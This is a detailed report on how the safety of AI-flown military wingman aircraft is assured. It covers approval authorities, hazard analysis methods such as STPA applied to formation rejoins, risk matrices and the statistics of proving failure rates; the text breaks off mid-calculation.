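# Assuring the safety of AI-enabled military aircraft in the air, on the ground and in the cockpit

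## Aircraft that fly as a team with AI, and who declares them safe

An uncrewed wingman is a jet with no pilot aboard that flies with crewed aircraft and takes broad orders from a person. The US Air Force calls its version the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA. Ground crews steer older military drones largely by remote control, but a fighter pilot is too busy flying to steer a second jet, so the wingman carries software that works out the turns, heights and speeds an order requires.

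Generally, no military aircraft flies until a named official has signed an approval for it. Assurance is the work of producing the evidence for that approval. For a team of crewed and AI-flown aircraft, the evidence has to come from the air, where software flies the wingman; from the ground, where people maintain, load and program the aircraft; and from the cockpit, where a pilot supervises the wingman while flying their own fighter.

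### The team

The smallest team is one crewed fighter and one uncrewed wingman. The fighter pilot assigns tasks and keeps the larger tactical decisions, a role the Air Force calls "quarterback". F-22s will take on the role first, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit For The First Time* (Trevithick, 2026). Other aircraft can also fill it. In an Australian trial, an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft that normally directs fighters, acted as quarterback to two wingmen, according to *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* (Defense News, 2026).

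People on the ground handle the wingman before and after the fighter pilot does. In April 2026 the Experimental Operations Unit, which the Air Force created to work out tactics for CCAs, spent about a week flying a YFQ-44A, a prototype made by the defence company Anduril, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its operators used a ruggedised laptop to upload mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and send new orders in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Its airmen also checked the jet before and after each flight and loaded and unloaded weapons. Anduril said that "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training were enough, but this is the manufacturer's account of one week with a prototype, and an Air Force photograph from the exercise shows Anduril's own technicians working on the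 jet beside the airmen.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit, expects no single operator to own a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) for a whole sortie. He said dozens of people could interact with it over a day, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of an officers' panel.

### Two layers of software

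Two layers of software sit between a pilot's order and the aircraft's movement. The lower layer, flight autonomy, keeps the aircraft stable and handles autopilot, take-off and landing. General Atomics, the other CCA manufacturer, flew automatic take-offs and landings with flight autonomy software separate from any mission software, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). The upper layer, mission autonomy, turns a person's order into manoeuvres and passes them to the lower layer. Jensen compared mission autonomy to the pilot in the seat.

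The pilot enters an order on a tablet in the fighter's cockpit, and a data link carries it to the wingman. There, the mission autonomy plans a course of action and passes the manoeuvres to the flight autonomy, which moves the control surfaces and throttle. For a patrol order, the mission autonomy would set the legs and turns of the pattern, and the flight autonomy would hold the jet steady along them. The wingman sends messages back over the link so that the pilot can check whether it is doing what the pilot intended. In a February 2026 trial, an F-22 pilot sent an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone standing in for a CCA, to waypoints, had it fly combat air patrol patterns and set it against simulated airborne threats, according to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026).

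The interface between the layers follows the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard owned by the US government under which any compliant mission software should connect to any compliant aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports that in February 2026 Anduril's YFQ-44A flew under Hivemind, from the software company Shield AI, and then switched to Anduril's own Lattice without landing. Aircraft manufacturers are responsible for making the two layers work together, according to a 2024 Air Force presentation cited in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

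Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that this split lets software vendors update their "AI pilots" without worrying about the safety of the aircraft, since the flight software is settled and the interfaces are standard. That is plausible for loss of control, provided the flight autonomy rejects any order that would take the airframe past its limits, but much weaker for collisions, because an aircraft in stable flight can still be at the wrong height. Jensen said the first things the mission software must master are staying in its airspace and avoiding other aircraft, and both are safety functions. In a strike package of 150 aircraft, Jensen said, every crew has to trust that the autonomous jets will keep to their assigned block of airspace. The mission software therefore needs its own safety evidence, which is harder to produce where it contains learned functions, meaning software whose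 behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules written by an engineer.

### Where the programmes stand

On 17 June 2026 the US Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. It bought the mission software separately. According to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, six firms may compete to supply the software over six years. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, received immediate funding for a first six-month contest, and the Air Force plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027. The production contracts cover the first three lots. The price is classified, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force's acquisition executive for fighters, put it at or below a third of an F-35's, or roughly $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces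 Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Helfrich also said that the April crash of a YFQ-42A prototype did not affect the choice.

The Air Force has committed to building the airframes about a year before it decides which software will command them, and that order matters to an assurance team.

In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight. The pilot gave high-level directives, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). The Air Force disclosed neither the manoeuvres nor the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The flight is good evidence that a pilot can direct a real collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) from the cockpit, and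 not only a stand-in. But it involved one wingman, and nobody outside the programme can tell from it how often the process would fail. The YFQ-44A also fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target in July, and the YFQ-42A did the same in November. Both were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

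Fleet plans are far ahead of this test record. The Air Force wants more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade, 500 ready for combat by 2032 and eventually about 1,000. Its fiscal 2027 budget request seeks $996.5 million plus $150 million in advance procurement. Air Force Times noted that this is the first request to ask Congress for money to buy CCAs and not just develop them. Growing from 150 to 500 would mean adding some 350 aircraft in two or three years, each of which needs maintainers, operators and an approval that covers its current software.

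Australia started earlier, with Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat. Its air force has eight Block 1 aircraft for testing and has ordered nine of the improved Block 2 and one Block 3, which puts it on course for ten operational aircraft by 2028, according to Defense News. In December 2025 an MQ-28 fired an AIM-120 at a target drone while a crewed F/A-18F supplied the targeting data. Earlier blocks had flown more than 150 test sorties by June 2026, according to 45eNord.ca's *La nouvelle chauve-souris fantôme plus grande de Boeing peut transporter des AMRAAM* (2026), and Block 3 adds control beyond line of sight, so it can also operate without a crewed fighter nearby. Boeing and the German firm Rheinmetall are offering Block 3 to Germany. On 2 December 2026, Australian Aviation's *Ghost Bat executes first successful air-to-ground bomb attack* (2026) reported the aircraft's first bomb release, of a GBU-39/B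 Small Diameter Bomb.

### Three kinds of assurance

Airworthiness is the fitness of an aircraft, in a defined configuration and within defined limits, to fly safely. The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) applies it to the configuration of an "air system", which it defines to include the control station, communications, support equipment and weapons as well as the aircraft. By that definition, the laptop at Edwards is part of what must be approved, and the pilot's tablet arguably is too. The version of the mission software presumably is as well, in which case the jet that switched from Hivemind to Lattice in mid-air flew in two configurations in one sortie.

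Airworthiness is a judgement about a design. Continuing airworthiness covers the maintenance, inspection and record-keeping that hold each aircraft to that design. The same policy requires inspection intervals, limits on the life and wear of parts, documented overhaul standards, training for maintainers, and special control of any part whose failure could destroy the aircraft or kill someone. Jensen hopes that when a unit dislikes something the CCA's software did, it can send the complaint to the vendor after landing and fly with corrected software the next morning. That would make it harder to establish whether a particular jet is still the one that the authority approved. Jensen conceded that such quick updates might be some way off.

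Human factors assurance is evidence that the people who fly, supervise or maintain a system can do their tasks reliably under realistic workloads. The Pentagon's airworthiness policy covers little of this directly. It requires an operator's manual and qualified operators, and leaves workload to the design criteria it cites. Jensen told the panel that the mental burden of managing wingmen on top of one's own formation is currently "quite high" and expected it to fall as the autonomy improves. That expectation is an informed prediction, but a safety argument would need measurements.

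None of the three is enough by itself. If a design relies on the pilot to call off a wingman that strays, its airworthiness approval depends on pilots being able to do so, which only tests with pilots can support. Those results apply only if the wingman in service behaves like the one tested, which depends on maintainers having loaded the right software.

### Who signs

Under the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025), the commander of Air Force Materiel Command holds the airworthiness authority in the US Air Force. The commander appoints a Technical Airworthiness Authority, who can issue approvals on the commander's behalf and leads the engineers who independently assess aircraft. Some of this authority is delegated further, for example to the Air Force's test centre, which signs military flight releases, according to a U.S. Air Force instruction.

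Aircraft rarely meet every criterion, and engineers treat each shortfall as a hazard and assess its risk. Under a U.S. Air Force airworthiness bulletin, the programme must remove the hazard, or a risk acceptance authority must accept the remaining risk, before anyone issues an approval. This authority is a named official who is answerable for the programme and is not the engineer who assessed the risk. The required rank rises with the risk. In acquisition programmes, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a programme executive officer can accept serious ones, and only the service's acquisition executive can accept high ones.

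Under the Pentagon's policy, risks from the loss of aircrew may not apply to uncrewed aircraft, but someone must still sign to accept the risks to people on the ground, property and the environment. This exemption suits an uncrewed wingman poorly, because the wingman flies close to a crewed fighter.

The Air Force's policy also lets commanders fly a mission when a timely assessment or approval is not feasible, as long as they take prudent measures to limit the risk.

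The United Kingdom divides the work differently, between a regulator and the officers who command the flying. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, and in 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator. The authority writes the rules, certifies aircraft types and audits those who fly them, but duty holders accept the risk. They are a chain of senior officers from the head of the service down to the commander of a station or force. Each is personally accountable for the risk to life from flying in their command, and must keep it tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, or stop the flying.

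Armed forces judge the safety of their own aircraft partly because the Chicago Convention of 1944, the basis of international civil aviation rules, excludes military aircraft. Civil rules also barely cover missile launches or flying in close formation in a war, and the Pentagon refers in its policy to safety suited to its own missions. The policy allows an approval to build on a civil or foreign certificate, as long as the military authority deals with every difference in configuration, use and environment.

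An air force has a strong incentive to approve an aircraft it badly wants. To guard against this, American rules require the airworthiness office to be "sufficiently independent" of acquisition programmes and operational pressure. Yet the centre that manages the CCA purchase belongs to Air Force Materiel Command, whose commander is also the airworthiness authority. The independence therefore depends on separate offices within the same command, and it will come under strain in a programme whose leaders prize speed. The British regulator is outside the commands that fly the aircraft, but within the same ministry.

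### Safe to fly, effective, lawful to use

An airworthiness approval covers less than the word "safe" may suggest. For the Ghost Bat's bomb release, it covers whether the bomb left the aircraft cleanly. Operational testers assess effectiveness, such as whether the bomb would hit its target in bad weather against an enemy who jams its signals. The Air Force has tied payment to effectiveness, and will pay a vendor's full licence fee only if the mission software gives crews a combat capability that fits their needs and feedback. A wingman could meet every airworthiness criterion and still be useless in a fight, and pressure to make it useful can conflict with the limits that made it safe.

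Whether an attack is lawful depends on the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. States also review new weapons for legality. The UK must do so under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and the US does so under its own policy. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. When a YFQ-44A fired its missile in July, Air Force Materiel Command stressed that humans had kept oversight of the weapon's release, which bears mainly on legality. A pilot who approves a shot still depends on target information from the wingman's sensors and software, and an airworthiness assessment does not test whether that information is true.

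## Finding hazards that cross air, ground and cockpit

An assurance team lists the ways the aircraft and the people around it could cause harm before choosing any tests, because a test yields evidence mainly about the hazards its designers had in mind. For example, if nobody thought about a wrongly set clock, a hundred good sorties with correct clocks won't show what happens when a clock is wrong.

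The rejoin is a useful example because it involves the air, the cockpit and the ground. The wingman starts some distance from a crewed fighter, flies to a set position beside and behind it, and stays there. The fighter's pilot orders the rejoin, and the wingman's software flies the approach using a mission plan and settings that people on the ground loaded before take-off.

In spring 2025 Colonel Derek Brannon, who directed the US Marine Corps office that plans future aviation, said the Marines still had a lot to learn before a drone could fly next to an F-35 with the two "not hitting each other", according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* (2025). Part of the difficulty is that the drone must know where the fighter is. The US Air Force had flown an AI-controlled test jet, the X-62A, in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, but it later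 emerged that the two aircraft had exchanged data throughout. The dogfight therefore did not show that the software could track another jet with the X-62A's own sensors. Automated systems have sensed and avoided traffic for decades, but TWZ notes that most of that work concerns controlled airspace, where flying is much less dynamic than in combat.

A year later the Marines called their wingman programme "on track", according to TWZ's *F-35s Quarterbacking Drones Seen As Gateway To USMC's 6th Gen Fighter* (2026). They were referring to milestones and funding, and gave no results on close flight.

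### What happens if a function fails

Functional hazard assessment is a way of working out what would happen if each of a system's functions were lost or went wrong. In civil aviation it is the first step in the process described in SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* describes a military version. Engineers list every function, including those that people perform, and divide the operation into phases. For each function they consider total loss, degraded performance, incorrect or accidental operation, bad timing and human error. They then judge how severe the effect would be in each phase and set a target probability.

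The ministry uses braking as its worked example. If an aircraft loses its ability to slow down without the crew knowing, the effect on landing is catastrophic, because the aircraft runs off the runway at high speed. The same loss while taxiing is "major", with a target of one in 100,000 or better. If the crew learns of the loss early enough to pick a more suitable airport and prepare the passengers, the effect on landing is reduced to "hazardous".

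The same method applies to the rejoin, where one function is tracking the fighter's position. If the wingman loses track of the fighter five miles out, it can hold off. If it loses track at 300 feet and the software detects the loss, it can turn away. If the tracked position is wrong at 300 feet and nothing detects the error, the two jets may collide, so that row needs the strictest target.

This method sorts hazards by severity well, and a team can use it before anyone has decided whether hardware, software or a person will perform each function. The British version also asks what hazards arise when everything works normally, so critics are unfair to it when they describe the method, as they sometimes do, as a search for broken parts. But the UK Ministry of Defence concedes that the result is only as good as the list of functions, and that engineers must carefully identify how functions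 depend on each other. Identifying those dependencies is hard for a wingman, because the functions belong to different organisations. The civil guidelines also leave aircraft already in service to companion documents, so a team that follows them exactly will analyse design and maintenance separately.

### Unsafe commands when nothing has broken

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from how a system is controlled, on the premise that accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example in which no component failed. A US Navy pilot fired a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead as part of a planned test. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software fired a live missile.

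The April 2026 crash of a YFQ-42A is a more recent case of a software fault. The review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The autopilot was a new one for hard manoeuvring and had flown about 43 times, whereas the company's standard autopilot had 9.3 million flight hours. The jet was a total loss, and the type flew again on 21 May after software changes, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). In STPA's terms, the controller acted on an incorrect model of the aircraft. The company attributes the error to the autopilot, but a ground crew could cause a similar one by recording the wrong fuel or weapons load.

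The method has four steps.

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people concerned cannot accept, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the rejoin, the main hazard is that the wingman comes closer to the fighter than the minimum distance. Turned around, the hazard becomes a constraint: the wingman must keep that distance.

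2. **Draw who controls what.** The drawing shows commands going down and feedback coming up. The pilot commands the mission autonomy, which commands the flight autonomy. Each controller holds a picture of what it controls, which the handbook calls a process model. The pilot may believe that the wingman is on the right when it is still crossing behind.

3. **Look for unsafe commands.** Analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe to give it, or to withhold it. They also ask when it would be unsafe to give it too early, too late or out of order, and, for a continuous command, to stop it too soon or hold it too long. Each answer must state the context. "The pilot orders a rejoin" is harmless by itself and becomes unsafe when another wingman is already in that position. A backup does not remove an entry from the list, because STPA assumes that the backup may not work on the day.

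4. **Explain how each could happen.** Suppose the pilot does not order the wingman to break off although it is closing too fast. The pilot may be watching a threat, or the display may still show the last good status. Analysts also look for commands that were correct but had no effect, such as an order to break off that the data link lost.

Each explanation leads to a requirement. For example, if a frozen display could hide the danger, the display must show how old its information is.

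### A neural-network wingman, on paper

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to almost the same manoeuvre. It analyses a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, in which a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation would fly a wingman into formation on a crewed lead. A run-time monitor, a separate program that alters unsafe commands before they reach the aircraft, would prevent collisions and keep the jet inside its permitted airspace.

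The analysis assumed easy flying conditions. The test aircraft would be the X-62A or a modified Learjet with a safety pilot aboard who could take control at any time. Two jets would fly by day in clear weather, with no enemy or other traffic nearby, and the lead would follow a planned path. The analysis covered only the time from when a test engineer switched the network on until it was switched off.

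The team listed five losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and a failed mission. Six hazards could lead to them. Four were physical: too little separation, loss of control, leaving the permitted airspace, and manoeuvres violent enough to harm the pilot or the airframe. The other two were losing the test data and not carrying out the planned operations.

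The resulting tables run from obvious dangers to ones that are easy to overlook:

| Unsafe action | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a path that breaks minimum separation | Training did not take safety limits into account | Penalise unsafe behaviour in training, or train with the monitor running |
| The monitor gives no protection when the wingman is too close | Someone switched it off and then on again after the wingman had already broken the limit | The interface checks the distance and warns before the monitor restarts |
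| The monitor sends an unsafe speed | It uses feet per second and the receiving unit expects knots | Both use the same units and format |
| The safety pilot takes over too early, which wastes the test | The pilot does not know the monitor's limits well | Brief the limits before every flight |
| The lead sends a report with the wrong time | An aircraft took off with its clock set wrongly | Set the time before take-off and keep the clocks synchronised in flight |

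The work changed the design by showing the team that it needed several extra feedback signals and that the interface should check a new airspace boundary before passing it to the monitor. This check would prevent anyone from setting a boundary that the wingman was already too close to avoid crossing.

Hobbs and colleagues also wrote softer rules that the network should learn to follow but the monitor would not enforce. Within 500 feet, for instance, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. Between 300 and 100 feet, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second. It should also keep 50 feet away from the path the lead has flown in the past minute, to avoid jet wash, the disturbed air behind a jet. The monitor does not account for jet wash, so Hobbs and colleagues assign that danger to the safety pilot.

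Much of the argument depends on the safety pilot, who takes control if the monitor fails and can look out of the window if the position data are wrong. This visual check is especially valuable because the network and the monitor receive the same position reports, so one bad report can cause errors in both. An operational wingman has nobody aboard, so every requirement that relies on the safety pilot must be met another way before the analysis can support a production aircraft. The pilot of the lead fighter is a poor substitute because, according to the study, the lead may not always have the wingman in sight.

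The study is a work in progress, according to its appendix, and the team had not yet decided how often the monitor could be allowed to miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily. It is useful for the requirements it identified, but it offers no evidence that a particular wingman meets them.

### The rejoin hazard list

Have Leash covers hazards in the air well but says little about those on the ground. Its diagram includes a ground station, but the published tables list no unsafe actions for it. Maintainers are not included as controllers, and their work appears only indirectly, in requirements to check instruments and set clocks before take-off. The list below keeps the study's entries on separation, the wrong rejoin position and the wrong time, and applies the same questions to an operational team in which a pilot, a ground operator and a maintainer all act on the wingman.

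| Who acts | Unsafe action | When it is unsafe | Whose analysis, done alone, misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission autonomy | Keeps closing on the fighter | It is too fast to stop before the minimum distance | Nobody's: an aircraft analysis finds it |
| Mission autonomy | Reports that it is in position | It has reached the position from an earlier order | Aircraft: the software completed the order it had |
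| Pilot | Orders a rejoin on the left | Another wingman is already there | Aircraft: an order counts as a valid input |
| Pilot | Does not order a break-off | The wingman is too close while the pilot is busy with a threat | Aircraft, if the design counts on the pilot |
| Pilot | Turns hard towards the wingman | The wingman cannot move away quickly enough | Cockpit, unless it includes the wingman's turning limits |
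| Ground operator | Sends the wingman a new order | The fighter pilot has just ordered a rejoin | Cockpit: it covers only the pilot's own orders |
| Ground operator | Uploads a plan with an old separation distance | The pilot's briefing used a new one | Aircraft and cockpit: each assumes the plan is right |
| Maintainer | Loads an approved but different software version | The pilot trained on a version that breaks off in another direction | Maintenance: the records are correct |
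| Maintainer | Releases the jet with its clock slightly wrong | The jet will fly in formation | Maintenance: the error barely matters to a jet flying alone |

At 400 knots a jet covers about 68 feet in a tenth of a second. If the wingman's clock is off by that much and its software uses the time on each report to estimate where the fighter is now, the estimate will be off by about 68 feet, more than the 50-foot gap between nose and tail that Hobbs and colleagues wanted. Their design checks whether incoming data look reasonable, but a steady error of this size would look smooth and could pass. The aircraft analysts assume the clock is correct, the maintainers may regard a tenth of a second as trivial, and the pilot sees a wingman that appears to be flying normally until it is too close. Finding the hazard requires tracing the error from the hangar to the formation.

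The hazard in the software row will become more common if vendors ever deliver the overnight corrections that Jensen hopes for. A maintainer could then load an update correctly and still hand the pilot a jet that behaves in unfamiliar ways. A better loading procedure would not solve this, so the requirement has to cover both maintenance and flight operations. For example, it could bar a new version from close formation until the pilots who will fly with it have trained on it.

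Two people with authority over the same jet create a different problem. Leveson and Thomas warn that a drawing of the control structure may show several controllers that can send conflicting commands, with no way to detect or resolve the conflict. In Have Leash, the ground station, the lead and the wingman's own crew can all stop the test. Sharing that power is fairly safe in a test, because a needless stop mostly just loses data, but sharing the power to steer is riskier. A rejoin therefore needs a rule about whose order counts at each moment, and the wingman has to show both people which order it is following.

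### Probabilities and completeness

The case for STPA over older methods is good, but part of it comes from the method's own advocates. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, concluded that the civil process, ARP 4761, had limited effectiveness for modern complex aircraft. Their comparison reran a single worked example. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), written before the conference publication, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin accepted this as a standard way to compare methods but was wary of overgeneralising from it. He agreed that engineers had to do better than the traditional techniques.

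*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes the broadest test, an exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Specialists from American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, NASA and the UN's civil aviation agency applied STPA to real systems that had already been through the standard process. They found real flaws that independent teams had overlooked. Most also believed that STPA would have caught the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but the causes of its crashes were already public when they gave that opinion. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, so the evaluation is not fully independent. The flaws the participants found are stronger evidence than their opinions, because investigators could compare the flaws with problems that later appeared in service.

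The specialists also said that companies are reluctant to bring a more powerful method to a regulator that has not adopted it, because the method may raise new concerns and lengthen certification. A military programme in a hurry has a similar reason to stay with a shorter list of hazards.

STPA gives no probabilities. A wingman team could finish the table above without learning whether the clock error will happen once in a hundred flights or once in a million, and the official who accepts the remaining risk needs some idea of which. Leveson and Thomas reply that failure probabilities assume random events, and that software and people do not fail at random as a worn bearing does. That is a good reason not to invent a failure rate for a program, but likelihood is still meaningful because the situations that expose a software flaw can be common or rare. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*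 (2021), a thesis, tries to address this by feeding STPA results into the Pentagon's risk matrix through a measure of how effective each mitigation is. This gives the official something to rank, although an effectiveness rating is not a measured frequency.

STPA also cannot prove that the list is complete. The handbook's claim that its categories of unsafe command are "provably complete" covers only the ways in which a given command can be unsafe. If an analyst leaves the maintainer out of the drawing, the list will have no entries for the maintainer, however carefully everyone works through the categories. The last step is also open-ended, since there is always another possible reason for a bad command. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for that step, partly so that reviewers can check for gaps.

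A formal structure helps find hazards involving controllers already in the control drawing. It helps less with physical effects because, according to the handbook, such a drawing does not usually show how close things are to each other. In the wingman study, the team identified the danger of flying through another aircraft's jet wash through interviews, before it had analysed any commands. This is a good reason to have pilots, ground operators and maintainers review the drawing before anyone relies on it.

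## Setting the safety target and counting the evidence it needs

The team has to write down how often it will tolerate the outcome of each entry in the rejoin hazard list. That figure determines which official must sign for the remaining risk and how much evidence the official can reasonably demand. For software that flies a jet, that evidence can require more flying than the whole fleet will do in decades.

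American programmes take their method from the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. This edition is still current, with one amendment from September 2023 on harm to civilians. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a Pentagon working group had listed 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, but a successor, 882F, was only a plan awaiting approval.

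### Severity, probability and risk

Engineers first assess how severe a mishap could be. They place it in a severity category if it meets any one of that category's criteria, which include environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
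| Marginal | Injury that costs one or more working days | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Less than $100,000 |

They then judge how likely the mishap is. The standard defines six levels in words, from "frequent" to "eliminated". Its only full set of numbers is an example in an appendix, and each programme may choose what to count, such as flight hours, missile firings or years of service. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) sets its own numbers, per flight hour or per sortie. Two mishaps in 10,000 flight hours would be "remote" on the standard's example scale but "probable", two levels worse, on the Air Force's, so anyone who reads "remote" in a safety document needs to know which scale it uses.

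Severity and probability together give the risk level. With the Air Force's numbers, the matrix looks like this:

| Probability | Mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 100 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 10 to 100 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 to 10 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
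| Remote | 0.1 to 1 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Less than 0.1 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Only senior acquisition officials can accept serious and high risks. For these risks, the standard also requires formal agreement from a representative of the people who will use the system or be exposed to it, and the representative must be equal in standing to the official who accepts the risk. In the Air Force, a high risk also goes through the commander of Air Force Materiel Command and the service's chief of safety.

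Engineers are supposed to derive design requirements from separate airworthiness criteria, not from this matrix, which is for judging shortfalls one hazard at a time. In practice, the matrix still sets a target. An aircraft can get a full military type certificate only if its remaining risks are low or medium, according to *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process* (Mueller, 2017). An aircraft with a serious or high risk flies on a military flight release, which may carry restrictions or a time limit.

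In 2024 the Department of the Air Force cut the number of signatures that major programmes need to get that certificate. The acquisition executive now accepts the high risks inherent in a design once, before the first flight, and the test centre manages the risks of testing from then on. The programme must report any new high risk immediately, and the executive reviews progress at least yearly. The change removed a series of slow approvals during testing, but the most senior signature before certification now comes before the aircraft has any flight hours.

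### When the price makes a crash catastrophic

The severity table rates a $10 million loss as catastrophic, the same as a death. A collaborative combat aircraft costs roughly $30 million, and even the target of about $25 million that a former Air Force secretary set, according to Shephard's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success*, is well above that threshold. Losing one in a crash is therefore catastrophic even if it happens in empty desert and hurts nobody. To reduce that hazard to medium risk, the programme has to show that the hazard causes fewer than one crash per million flight hours.

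The MQ-58 Valkyrie, another uncrewed jet, now costs $6 million to $8 million (Trevithick, 2026, *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*). Judged by its price alone, the same crash is only critical, and the risk is medium at any rate below one per 100,000 hours. The more expensive jet must be ten times as reliable to reach the same risk level, even if both crash in equally empty desert. An aircraft costing less than $1 million would never rise above serious risk on cost alone, even if it crashed on every sortie.

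The standard counts damaged buildings, clean-up, injuries and fines as well as the aircraft's price, so the loss from a Valkyrie hitting a hangar could easily exceed $10 million. That limit has not changed since 2012, so inflation alone can push an aircraft's price over it.

It is reasonable to count financial losses, because taxpayers pay for the jets and an air force with 150 wingmen will miss each one it loses. But if financial losses and harm to people share a single label, the official can't tell from it which is at risk, and the two call for different remedies.

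The U.S. Air Force scales its scrutiny of uncrewed aircraft according to weight, replacement cost and where the aircraft will fly, under its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Airworthiness (AW)* (2020). Lighter types can go through a simplified assessment. The heaviest groups go through the full process unless the aircraft costs less than $1 million and the approval is only for flight tests. A collaborative combat aircraft is far too expensive for that exception. A flying weapon designed for a single use counts as a munition and falls outside these rules. For the smallest drones, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) moved the decision much further down the ranks, letting colonels and their equivalents grant authority to operate them.

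### Britain's test of risk to life

The British duty holders' standard of "as low as reasonably practicable" comes from civil safety law, which requires a person to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. The Military Aviation Authority (2026) applies the same idea to its own rules. Where Parliament has exempted a military activity from civil law, defence regulation must, so far as is reasonably practicable, produce outcomes at least as good as that law would require.

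Britain also sorts uncrewed aircraft into categories by the risk they pose, so a small drone over an empty range gets much less scrutiny than a large one over a town. The authority is reviewing those rules this year, partly to clarify what certification one of the middle categories needs. It also plans guidance on AI, which it expects to be advisory.

For a rejoin, a safety target based on the pilot's risk of death differs from one based on the wingman's price. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's civil safety regulator, has long treated a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year as the limit for workers and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for the public. Suppose a pilot flies 200 hours a year beside a wingman, and fatal collisions happen once per 100,000 hours. That pilot's risk is 1 in 500 a year, twice the civil limit for workers. At one collision per million hours, the risk falls to 1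 in 5,000, which is within the limit, though the duty holder would still have to take any reasonable measure to reduce it further. The civil figures do not bind a fighter squadron, and pilots also face other risks.

The British "reasonably practicable" standard does not include a number for a test team to aim for, and two honest officers can disagree about whether one more safeguard is worth its cost. The numbers come from separate design safety targets, and under a British proposal of October 2025 each aircraft type's safety assessment would describe the targets used, according to the Military Aviation Authority.

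### Three million clean hours

Suppose the team settles on one failure per million flight hours and wants to prove it by flying. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which that record would have been a 5% fluke:

P(no failures in n hours) = e^(−λn) = 0.05

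λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Lowering the upper limit to one failure per million hours requires three million failure-free hours.

One failure changes the equation, because the team must now allow for records with either no failures or one:

e^(−λn) × (1 + λn) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 4.7 / n

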